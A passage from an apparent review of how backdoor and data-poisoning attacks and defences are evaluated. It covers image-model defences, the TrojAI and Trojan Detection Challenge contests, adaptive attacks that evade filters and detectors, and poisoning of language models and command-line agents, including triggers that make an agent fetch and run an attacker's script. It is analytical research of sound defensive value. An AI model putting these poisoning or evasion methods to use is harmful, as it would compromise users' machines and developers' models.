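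Differences in settings may also help explain why the same defence gets such different scores. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, NAD left an average ASR of 1.4%, compared with 33% in the table above, with almost the same clean accuracy. The attacks also differed, since those tests did not include Narcissus or AdvDoor.

Official code can also be unreliable. *BackFed*, a benchmark for federated learning (where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data), reports that bugs in the official code of several attacks had inflated those attacks' results.

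### A fairer way to tune

A defender who doesn't know the real attack can plant their own backdoor and tune against it. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) uses this method to choose ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate. The planted backdoor has a trigger that covers 5% to 10% of the input, which makes it easier to learn than any realistic backdoor. The method measures the smallest share of poisoned data at which the model suddenly starts to learn this backdoor, then searches for settings that raise that threshold without reducing accuracy much. With the chosen settings, real backdoors also needed three to five times as much poisoned data.

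The same idea could be used to tune a defence, but one easy stand-in wouldn't be enough. A model that is slow to learn an easy backdoor should be even slower to learn a hard one, but a defence can remove the easy one and miss the hard one. ABL, for example, is most likely to catch a backdoor that the network learns quickly. The stand-ins should therefore include a patch, a faint overlay and a clean-label trigger.

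A fair rule could give each defence the same clean sample and the same number of attempts, say 20 settings per dataset and network. The tester runs each setting against the three stand-in attacks and rejects any that lowers clean accuracy by more than 3 points. From the rest, the tester picks the setting whose highest ASR across the stand-ins is lowest. The tester then keeps that setting unchanged for the real test, which uses attacks and target classes not used in tuning. This lets the defence adapt to a new dataset, but only in ways a real user could copy. Publishing the results for the default settings as well would show how much the tuning helped.

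Tuning takes many runs because defences add many settings. According to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, ABL alone adds a loss threshold, the share of examples to isolate and the split between early and late training. Trying 20 combinations of settings with each of three stand-ins takes 60 runs for every combination of defence, dataset and network.

### Time limits and computing cost

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments. The 2,798 successful runs in their main comparison took over 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 60 tuning runs would take nearly four days. Including preparation and failed runs, the study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet-1K runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory.

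AIBD, PDB and incompatibility clustering have no ImageNet-1K results because they didn't finish within ten hours. PDB's failure there differs from NAD's because nobody measured whether PDB removes backdoors from ImageNet-1K models. A fixed time limit also disadvantages defences that act during training, since training an ImageNet-1K network from scratch on one graphics card can take longer than that.

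A limit set as a multiple of ordinary training time would be fairer. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ordinary training took 1,052 seconds and training with PDB took 3,360, about three times as long. DBD took 13 times as long as ordinary training, and Zhu and colleagues' own defence took about a quarter longer. Of these three defences, only DBD would have exceeded a limit of five times ordinary training time.

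The computation required also limits how often researchers can repeat a test. Abad and colleagues repeated each defence ten times in only one setting, with BadNets poisoning 0.5% of CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-18 as the victim model. The ASR often varied widely across those repeats, so small differences elsewhere in their results may be due to chance.

### The detector case study

Abad and colleagues also poisoned ten models and checked whether Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN would flag them. Among the attacks that worked, the detectors caught BadNets and AdvDoor on several architectures but missed Narcissus. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn needed code changes to process MNIST's greyscale images.

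On MNIST, the models attacked with Narcissus and AdvDoor had no working backdoor, so the low detection rates for these attacks aren't evidence against the detectors. A larger problem is that the researchers describe testing only poisoned models. A detector that flags every model would get a perfect score, so the results can't show how often these detectors raise false alarms. With ten models, a detection rate also has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

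### What a 2026 defence paper tests

Zhu and colleagues' August 2026 paper includes many of the tests that the review found missing. It compares the side-branch defence with ten others against ten attacks, four of them clean-label. It also reports training time, results at poisoning rates from 1% to 50%, and results against three attacks designed with the defence in mind.

On clean CIFAR-10 data, the new defence lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, while the other ten defences lowered it by between 4 and 21 points. On poisoned CIFAR-10 data with a ResNet-18, the new defence cut the average attack success rate from 94.5% to 0.4% and lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

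There is much less evidence for large images. On ImageNet-1K, Zhu and colleagues tested only BadNets, on three pre-trained vision transformers, with no other defence for comparison. When they poisoned 1% of the data, the attack failed on the two smaller transformers even without a defence. On the largest, the defence cut the ASR from 97% to 1.3%. In a harder test with 10% of the data poisoned, BadNets succeeded at least 97% of the time on all three models without the defence and less than 1% of the time with it. The paper's tables don't show how much these results vary between repeated runs.

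## Testing on hidden models and against attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually adjust a defence based on how well it stops the same attacks they will later report, which makes the published score too optimistic. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a detector on 100 models, and each version has a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so if the 20 scores vary independently, the best one will be about 79% on average. On new models, that version will average 70%.

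Testing on hidden models removes this kind of luck. But if the hidden models contain the same attacks as the development models, a defence that works only on those attacks will still do well. Exposing that weakness requires a new attack, preferably designed by someone who has studied the defence.

### How TrojAI hid its test models

TrojAI was a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and NIST ran its tests. The programme started in 2020 with image classifiers and later added object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models. The testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to TrojAI's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

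In each round, the testers published some models for teams to develop detectors on and kept the test models on NIST's servers. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, which the testers ran without an internet connection, and got a score back. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, so they could have fitted their detectors to the hidden models by keeping whatever changes raised the score. To check for this, the testers kept a third group in most rounds, the holdout models, which they used sparingly.

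The testers trained models from scratch where they could. Detection is much easier when every model in a round is a fine-tuned copy of one public model, because a detector can compare each copy with the original and look for odd changes.

The first scoring rule was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, so lower is better. Always answering "50%" scores 0.69, and the target in early rounds was 0.345. A wrong answer scores 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%, so teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. This improved their scores without helping them find more backdoors. The programme later switched to AUROC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

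### Results by round

| Round | Published models | Hidden test models | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images, August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | Two teams did well, but their detectors did much worse on later rounds |
| Images, December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | Three teams did well, but none of their detectors did well on the next round |
| Images, February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | Two teams did well, and one team's detectors also worked on August 2020 models |
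| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 | Most detectors did almost as well on weaker backdoors |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | Four teams had a perfect AUROC |
| Repairing language models, October 2024 | 2 | 21 | The best repair score was 0.52 |

The first three rows show that a good score in one round is a poor guide to the next, even when both rounds use image classifiers. NIST warns on its leaderboard page that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and don't indicate a detector's general quality. One team did improve over time, perhaps because it had seen more kinds of model by the third round.

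The hidden models also exposed overfitting within a round. In February 2021, three submissions in a row from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but beat the target on the hidden ones. In the cases that Reese and colleagues examined, detectors didn't score much better on the test models than on the holdout models, so there was little sign that teams had fitted them to the test set by resubmitting.

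The four perfect scores in April 2024 probably weren't luck. If six of the 12 test models had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank them perfectly only once in 924 attempts. But the result is weaker than it looks, because the round included only backdoors that worked at least 95% of the time. When the testers ran the same four detectors on a set with 12 less reliable backdoored models, results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In the question-answering round, by contrast, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

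Detectors generally still worked when a model's architecture or source dataset changed, but they were very sensitive to its learning rate, number of epochs and trigger, all of which an attacker may be able to influence.

Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods, weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but it worked less well on large models and when teams had few example models to learn from. Trigger inversion, the method behind Neural Cleanse, needs much more computation but held up better as models grew. Both kinds of detector raised false alarms on clean models that had learned shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

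### A repair score that rewards doing nothing

In its final year, TrojAI also tested methods for removing backdoors. It scored them by "Fidelity":

Fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

Fidelity avoids a problem with the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which was 0.57 for a ruined model and 0.50 for an undefended one in the earlier worked example. Their fidelity scores are 0.11 and 0, while the defence that worked scores 0.93.

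The problem recurs when the test includes clean models, which have no backdoor to remove. TrojAI sets the first factor to 1 for these models, so a method that changes nothing gets full marks on every one. Judging by the leaderboard averages, 12 of the 21 models in the October 2024 round had backdoors, so doing nothing would have scored 9/21, or 0.43. The best entry in a late-2024 snapshot scored 0.52, and its repaired models still responded to the trigger 66% of the time, compared with roughly 80% before repair. Separate scores for clean and backdoored models would have made this small improvement obvious.

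### The Trojan Detection Challenges

Most of the backdoors in TrojAI's models were not designed to evade detectors. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that used backdoors designed to be hard to find. The organisers fine-tuned clean networks to add a backdoor while keeping them similar to clean ones. The detection track used 3,000 small image classifiers, half of them backdoored. The rules on CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* page allowed each team only five submissions to the final test, which limited how much teams could learn from their scores.

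| Task | Best existing method | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting backdoored networks (AUROC) | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Naming the attacker's class (accuracy) | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locating the trigger (overlap with the true area) | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: detecting a competitor's backdoors (AUROC) | 60.3% | 100% |

In a separate track, teams built the backdoored networks themselves and tried to get them past three existing detectors. Each team submitted 200 networks whose backdoors had to work more than 97% of the time. The best of the three detectors had an AUROC of 94% on ordinary backdoors and 74% on the organisers' harder ones, but only 49% to 54% on the top three entries, which is about the same as guessing. (The scoring had a flaw. Teams gained by pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, but a detector at 30% is as informative as one at 70%, because a user can reverse its ranking.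 Mazeika and colleagues say the top entries still beat the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this.)

For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make new networks. Existing detectors did little better than chance, but two teams wrote new ones that separated the clean and backdoored networks perfectly. So attackers and defenders each won when they could design their method against the other side's fixed one. A company that keeps its old models can benefit by scanning them again when better detectors appear.

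In the detection track, teams had labelled examples of the same attacks on the same kinds of network, and most winners used different methods for different datasets. A company that scans a downloaded model seldom has such examples, so the near-perfect scores don't mean that detection is solved. The 2023 challenge moved to language models and asked teams to recover the text of the triggers, which is a different task from classifying models as clean or backdoored.

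### Why most alarms may be false

About half of the models in these contests had backdoors. Among models that a company might download, the share is probably far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1% of 10,000 models have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 backdoored models | 90 | 10 |
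| 9,900 clean models | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. If half of the models had backdoors, as in the contests, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. AUROC doesn't show this difference because it doesn't depend on how common backdoors are.

The detector is still useful for screening. An alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, and no alarm lowers it to 0.1%. But a company that discarded every flagged model would mostly discard clean ones. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct.

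Showing that a detector is that good takes a lot of clean models. The largest image rounds in TrojAI had 288 test models, about 144 of them clean. A detector that raised no false alarms on 144 clean models could still wrongly flag 2% of clean models in general.

A second detector can help. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, both will flag 81 backdoored models and about 25 clean ones, so 77% of the models flagged by both will be backdoored. In practice the gain will be smaller if both detectors react to the same natural shortcuts in clean models.

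### Attacks designed to break a defence's assumption

Contest organisers choose their attacks before they see the detectors, but a real attacker can read about a defence first. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every backdoor defence depends on some assumption about the data or the attack, because finding poisons without one isn't a well-defined task. To test a defence adaptively, evaluators identify its assumption and use an attack that violates it. The attacker's access should stay the same so that the comparison is fair.

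Many filters, including activation clustering, assume that a network represents poisoned images differently from genuine images of the target class. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that six standard attacks do produce this difference. They then designed two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that change only the training data and make the network's representations of poisoned and genuine images overlap.

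They ran four filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled poisons per attack in most cases, retrained a small ResNet on what each filter left, and measured the attack success rate (ASR):

| Filter | Six standard attacks, average | Six standard attacks, highest | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 99.9% | 77% | 98% |
| Spectral signatures | 45% | 96% | 62% | 93% |
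| Activation clustering | 64% | 95% | 76% | 98% |
| SCAn | 28% | 88% | 78% | 98% |
| SPECTRE | 3% | 8% | 69% | 95% |

The SPECTRE row is the most informative. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poisons from every standard attack, so it would look almost perfect in a test with only those attacks. But it removed only 7% of Adap-Blend's poisons and none of Adap-Patch's. The other three filters each failed against at least one standard attack, which was enough to show that they were unreliable without an adaptive attack.

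The adaptive attacks have limits too. Adap-Blend succeeds less often than ordinary Blended when there is no defence (77% against 89%), and both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisons. Qi and colleagues could still find some difference between poisoned and clean images when they knew which were which, so a better filter might catch these attacks. The results don't apply to defences that make a different assumption, such as Neural Cleanse's assumption that the trigger is small.

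Many defence papers include an adaptive test, but these tests can be weak. Researchers who attack their own defence have little reason to try hard, and a failed attack may only mean that they chose a poor one. A test is more convincing when another team attacks the defence, as in the hard-to-detect track of the 2022 challenge.

### Backdoors that return after further training

A defence can bring the ASR close to zero without removing everything the network learned about the trigger. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this on models that five defences had apparently cleaned. They trained each model for five more epochs on 1,000 images, which included fewer than 1% as many poisons as the original attack. The backdoors quickly came back. The ASR rose by an average of about 82 points after adversarial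 neuron pruning (ANP) and 85 points after a fine-tuning method called FST, two of the best defences.

To check whether any network could learn a backdoor from so few poisons, the researchers gave clean models the same training. The clean models' ASR stayed low. The researchers also tried an ideal defence that fine-tunes the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, the ASR was 1.3% after this defence and only 2.2% after the extra training. A real defender doesn't know the trigger, but the result shows that lasting removal is possible.

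Min and colleagues suggest that ordinary defences stop too early, as soon as the ASR is low, when the weights are still close to those of the backdoored model. Their own defence, path-aware minimisation (PAM), reconstructs an approximate trigger and uses it to push the weights further away. These are its average results with 5% of the data poisoned:

| | ASR before defence | ASR after PAM | ASR after further training | Clean accuracy lost to PAM |
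| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 1.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 97% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 3.3 points |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 4.9 points |

PAM lasts much better than the older defences, though the paper's summary slightly overstates the results. The summary reports an average ASR below 4.5% after further training on all three datasets and an accuracy loss of around 2%, but the Tiny ImageNet results don't fit either claim. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also used different settings for different attacks, which a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do. However, they found that the exact setting mattered little above a certain value, and they suggest choosing it by clean accuracy, which a defender can measure.

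The extra training in this test includes poisoned examples, so the test doesn't show that backdoors return when a company fine-tunes a model on clean data. The risk is greatest for a company that keeps collecting data from a source the attacker can still reach. Some backdoors in language models also survive safety training.

### Backdoors that respond to a changed trigger

An attacker who can't influence later training may still be able to change the trigger. Min and colleagues found that small changes to triggered images raised the ASR of supposedly cleaned CIFAR-10 models by an average of 66 percentage points. The same method had little effect on clean models, which suggests it relied on what remained of the backdoor. The method was less successful when the attacker had prepared the changes for a different defence, with an average ASR of 32%.

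Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, ran a larger test with seven attacks and six defences. (This is a different group from the two Zhu groups in earlier sections.) On CIFAR-10, the average ASR after defence was 17% with the original trigger. With a slightly changed trigger, it was 94% if the attacker knew the defended model's weights and 60% if the attacker could only query the model.

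These figures need a comparison with clean models, because small, carefully chosen changes to an image can fool almost any image classifier. Zhu and colleagues made that comparison:

| | Clean model, weights known | Defended model, weights known | Clean model, queries only | Defended model, queries only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85% | 94% | 57% | 60% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 69% | 85% | 44% | 51% |
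| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 53% | 67% | 51% | 62% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 40% | 71% | 14% | 41% |

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, most of the apparent return of the backdoor would also have happened in a model that never had one. The evidence is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the defended models were about 30 points more vulnerable than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues also found that the neurons most involved in the backdoor still responded to the original trigger similarly in defended and backdoored models. The changed trigger usually worked better when the responses were more similar.

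Adding random noise to every incoming image is a weak remedy. In tests on four defences, noise strong enough to cut clean accuracy to about 70% or less still left an attack success rate (ASR) between 57% and 75%.

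## Comparing poisoning attacks on language models

Attack success is harder to measure on a language model, which writes free text, than on an image classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. The tester has to decide which answers count as successful attacks. If the attacker wants particular wording, such as a brand name or a command, the tester can search each answer for it. If the attacker wants a hostile tone or harmful advice, the tester usually needs another model to judge the answers, and that model's errors affect the measured attack success rate (ASR).

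An attacker can poison any of a language model's training stages, and later stages can weaken a backdoor or activate it. An attacker can also poison the documents the model searches for answers, without changing the model itself. Most benchmarks cover only one of these routes, so their results can't be combined into a single ranking.

### Five triggers on four tasks

BackdoorLLM, by Li and colleagues, compares five attacks that poison fine-tuning data and differ mainly in their triggers. The attacker wants the model to mislabel the sentiment of a text, answer in a hostile tone, refuse harmless instructions or comply with harmful ones (a jailbreak). The table shows the ASR with the trigger, averaged over four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

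| Attack | Trigger | Wrong label | Hostile tone | Refusal | Jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random place | 100% | 79% | 92% | 89% |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start | 97% | 52% | 94% | 87% |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start | 96% | 10% | 63% | 86% |
| MTBA | one of these three, chosen at random | 96% | 19% | 92% | 85% |
| CTBA | all three at once | 99% | 81% | 85% | 88% |

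(Sleeper is not the image attack called Sleeper Agent.)

Almost every attack scores close to 100% on the label task, so the five triggers appear to work about equally well there. But on the tone task, Sleeper reached only 5% to 13%, depending on the model, while BadNets reached 65% to 92%. The order also changes between tasks. On Llama-2-7B, VPI had the highest refusal rate (99%) but came fourth at changing the tone (14%). A ranking from one task is therefore weak evidence of how the attacks rank on the others, and the label task is a particularly poor choice because its scores are so close together.

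The jailbreak scores can't rank the attacks either. Most of the printed percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 99 prompts. With that many prompts, each four-model average has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 4-point gap between the best and worst attacks could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues suggest that Sleeper does badly on the tone task because a number like 2024 isn't distinctive enough. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same trigger reached at least 91% on the label task with every model and 93% on the refusal task with Llama-2-13B. The behaviour being triggered probably matters too. The hostile answers in the paper's examples begin with "You are stupid", and chat models have learned to avoid such insults, whereas they have already learned to refuse requests. There is also some doubt that the trigger was 2024, because the example prompts for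 the tone and refusal tasks contain 2023.

Using several triggers makes MTBA less effective. It averages 19% on the tone task, but would average 47% if each of its three triggers worked as well as it does alone. The gap probably arises because each trigger appears in only about a third of the poisons.

### The same attack in two benchmarks

*ELBA-Bench* covers 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models in more than 1,300 experiments. In the attacks that don't use fine-tuning, the attacker puts poisoned examples into the prompt. These attacks also work on closed models such as GPT-4, whose weights the attacker can't change.

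On the same dataset, BadNets succeeds at changing Llama-2-7B's sentiment labels 100% of the time in BackdoorLLM but only 51.5% of the time in ELBA-Bench. With only two labels, an unpoisoned model would score about the same as the ELBA-Bench result. BadNets also scored close to chance on that model in three other ELBA-Bench tests (54% with two classes, 27% with four and 8% with 14), but it scored 99% in a fifth, on Twitter posts. The backdoor seems to have worked fully in one test and not at all in the other four, so an average of the five ELBA-Bench scores would be misleading.

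Small differences in training can determine whether an attack succeeds. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) trained 72 poisoned models using two learning rates, two poison counts and two random seeds. No model reached an ASR of 60% at the lower learning rate, but five of the nine models in the main test (100 poisons, first seed) did at the higher one. Testing only the lower rate would have made the attack look weak.

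ELBA-Bench also reports clean accuracy and a false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a wrong trigger that still produce the attacker's output. On Llama-2-7B, VPI and CBA (the attack that BackdoorLLM calls CTBA) both had an ASR of 100% on the Twitter posts. But false triggers set off VPI 10.5% of the time and CBA 99% of the time, so a developer would be much more likely to discover the CBA backdoor by accident.

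The paper concludes that fine-tuning attacks consistently beat attacks that involve no training on classification tasks. Its own results include exceptions. On the sentiment task, the prompt-based attack IBAttack scored 100%, while BadNets scored 51.5%.

A trigger may also have to survive data preparation, because developers sometimes have a language model rewrite examples before training on them. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026; not the Wu group behind BackdoorBench) tested four triggers against such rewriting in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*. Three rewriting models removed every rare-word trigger and almost every invisible character. They kept a trigger based on the topic of AI in at least 99.6% of examples, and one based on the format of the answer options in all of them. BadNets' trigger, "BadMagic", is a rare word, so the attack's lead in BackdoorLLM might disappear if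 the victim rewrites the data.

### Poisoned preferences

In preference training, each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which people (or another model) preferred. In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested two types of attack that change 3% to 5% of these examples, using 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In content injection, the attacker edits preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. In alignment deterioration, the attacker swaps preferred and rejected answers so that the model becomes less helpful, truthful, honest or good at following instructions. All eight scenarios use the same trigger, "What do you think?" at the end of the prompt.

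The researchers counted only the change from an unpoisoned model as an attack's success. For content injection, this is how often the poisoned model mentions the name when the trigger is present, minus how often an unpoisoned model mentions it. For alignment deterioration, it is the drop in the score from a reward model, which grades answers automatically.

Content injection ranged from under 1% on Yi-1.5-9B to 82% on Qwen-1.5-14B, averaged over the four names. But a low score for one name and trigger doesn't show that a model is resistant. Llama-3-8B mentioned Trump 86% of the time and Tesla only 6%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the trigger with "SUDO", the Tesla rate rose to 97%, but with "please" it was 7%. Triggers that fit badly into the surrounding text generally worked best, though they are also easier for someone checking the data to notice.

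Another experiment used years as triggers. The poisoned examples contained "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025", and the clean ones contained 2022 or 2023. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), although neither year appeared in training. The model had apparently learned to treat any year from 2024 onwards as a trigger, which a test with only the exact trigger would miss.

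A year was also a strong trigger here, unlike in the BackdoorLLM tone test. This may be because every clean example contained a different year, so the model had to learn which years mattered. Similarly, in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Qwen3-8B needed clean examples to learn a backdoor that switched its answers to German, whether it was trained on 500 poisoned examples or 100,000.

### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

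Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate r from 0.01% to 5% and measured f, the share of answers that mention the name. They report a log-linear relationship. For Tesla on Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

The measured values fit natural logarithms, so each extra percentage point of poison multiplies f by e^1.43, or about 4.2. At r = 3%, the formula gives 4.5%, close to the measured 5.6%.

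The formula suggests that a tiny amount of poison has little effect, since going from no poison to 0.1% multiplies f by only 1.15. The paper takes the relationship as a sign of the opposite, that even a tiny amount can change a model substantially. Some of the fits are also far off at r = 3%. The line for Trump on Llama-3-8B predicts that 189% of answers will mention him, and the line for Tesla on Qwen-1.5-14B predicts 6.5% where the main experiment found 65%. The fits are useful for showing that the effect accelerates over part of the range, but not for predicting the effect of a particular budget.

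### Preferring an answer is not the same as writing it

BenchDoor is a family of attacks in which the poisoned data also raises the model's benchmark score, which gives developers a reason to use the data. With ordinary fine-tuning, Wu and colleagues got an attack success rate (ASR) of 82% to 100% in all 30 combinations of task, model and scenario. They then tried preference training on two models, poisoning 10% of the pairs to make the model express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI.

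| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers the attacker's answer in poisoned training pairs, before | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Prefers the attacker's answer in poisoned training pairs, after | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| Writes the attacker's output on new prompts, before | 1% | 1% |
| Writes the attacker's output on new prompts, after | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned nearly all of the poisoned preferences but seldom acted on them. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), helps explain how this can happen. It increases

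log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

where p is the probability that the model writes that answer. Suppose the attacker's answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the rejected answer 1 in 10,000. The model prefers the attacker's answer by ten to one, but it writes something else 99.9% of the time.

This may not be the only cause. The table's top half uses training pairs and its bottom half uses new prompts, so the models may also have failed to generalise. Checking their preferences on new pairs would separate the two explanations. DPO can still produce a strong backdoor, since Fu and colleagues used it to get Qwen-1.5-14B to mention Starbucks 98% of the time. The BenchDoor results also come from single runs, with different models for fine-tuning and preference training. Still, a tester who measured only preferences would have reported a nearly perfect attack.

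### A backdoor from pre-training to a finished agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the study of command-line agents mentioned earlier, comes from researchers at Berkeley, Illinois, Anthropic and elsewhere. They pre-trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They followed this with clean training, first on example answers, then on preferences, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from a particular address.

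The study compared two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations are fake conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and responds with the attacker's command. Declarations are ordinary-looking documents, such as manuals or forum answers, that state as fact that the trigger and command are connected. The study also compared a rare string as the trigger, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, with any file path containing "anthropic", which may already be in the user's request.

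For each of about 1,000 prompts, the researchers drew 32 answers and counted the prompt as a success if a text match found the command in any of them. On the 4-billion-parameter model, declarations with the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for declarations with the rare string and 3.2% for demonstrations. A judge model checked a sample of the matched commands from declarations with the file-path trigger and rated 98.5% of them as commands that would have run the script.

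The file-path trigger's lead over the rare string may be partly due to the prompts. The file-path prompts are requests to set something up, for which running a downloaded script is a natural step. The rare-string prompts are unrelated tasks, and the researchers removed any that asked for a download or installation. The reported checks for false alarms also don't include set-up requests without the special path, so it isn't clear how often those would set off the backdoor.

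Testing this attack straight after pre-training would have been misleading. At that stage it succeeded on an average of only 30% of prompts, ranging from 1% to 85% across three random seeds. After fine-tuning on clean example answers, the success rate was 92%, probably because the model had learned the format in which an agent gives commands. The two later stages hardly changed this rate.

### What 92.7% means for a single answer

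If all prompts were equally vulnerable and all answers independent, the any-of-32 rate would give the chance p that a single answer contains the command:

1 − (1 − p)^32 = 0.927, so p = 1 − 0.073^(1/32) ≈ 0.08

That is about 8%. The same study also measured the single-answer rate, and it was far higher:

| Model size | Any of 32 answers | Single answer, implied | Single answer, measured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
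| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 2.3% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 8% | 50.9% |

The calculation fails mainly because the prompts aren't equally vulnerable. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of success per answer, practically all of them would succeed at least once in 32 answers. The results would make sense if 7.3% of prompts never succeeded and the rest succeeded on about 55% of answers. The three models in each average also differ, with single-answer success rates from 37% to 62% at the largest size.

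It is reasonable to assume that answers sampled separately from the same prompt are independent, but this may not hold when people use the agent. Attempts within one session share a conversation, so if the trigger fails once, it may be more likely to fail again.

For an ordinary user who makes one request with the trigger, the risk is therefore about 51%. That is much lower than 92.7%, but still very high for a command that gives an attacker control of the user's machine.

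### Does a larger model resist poisoning better?

PoisonBench tested six model families at more than one size. The table compares scores for the smallest and largest versions of each, averaged over four scenarios per attack. Alignment deterioration is measured in points on the reward model's scale.

| Family | Parameters | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 → 32 billion | 8% → 54% | 16 → 33 |
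| Qwen-1.5 | 4 → 14 billion | 37% → 82% | 24 → 29 |
| Llama-2 | 7 → 13 billion | 67% → 12% | 20 → 24 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 → 9 billion | 11% → 9% | 20 → 25 |
| OLMo | 1 → 7 billion | 10% → 15% | 13 → 17 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 → 9 billion | 2% → 1% | 24 → 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size doesn't consistently protect a model. This fits the results for content injection, where larger models were more vulnerable in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. Under alignment deterioration, however, the larger model lost more answer quality in all six families, perhaps partly because its answers were better to begin with.

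An attack can also look stronger on a more capable model because the model is better at the underlying task. BackdoorLLM includes BadChain, which hijacks a model's reasoning through poisoned examples in the prompt. In school maths problems, the attacker wants the model to multiply the correct answer by 2.1. The share of answers that matched this target rose from 9% on Llama-2-7B to 39% on Llama-2-70B and 84% on Llama-3-70B. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that more capable models are more vulnerable, but much of the rise reflects differences in mathematical ability. A model has to solve the problem before it can multiply the answer, and Llama-2-7B solves only 21% of these problems without an attack. It inserted the attacker's extra step 83% of the time, compared with 95% and 99% for the two larger models.

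Attacks that edit a model's weights showed the reverse pattern in BackdoorLLM. BadEdit changed at least 92% of sentiment labels on two models with 1.1 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only 61% to 89% on models with 7 and 8 billion. Size may not be the cause, because these models come from different families and BadEdit was developed on GPT-2.

BackdoorLLM shows no clear trend between model size and the success of data poisoning. Three jailbreak attacks succeeded 81% to 86% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, about the same as on Llama-2-7B. Some of these scores may be based on very few prompts, since 84.21%, for example, is what 16 successes out of 19 would give.

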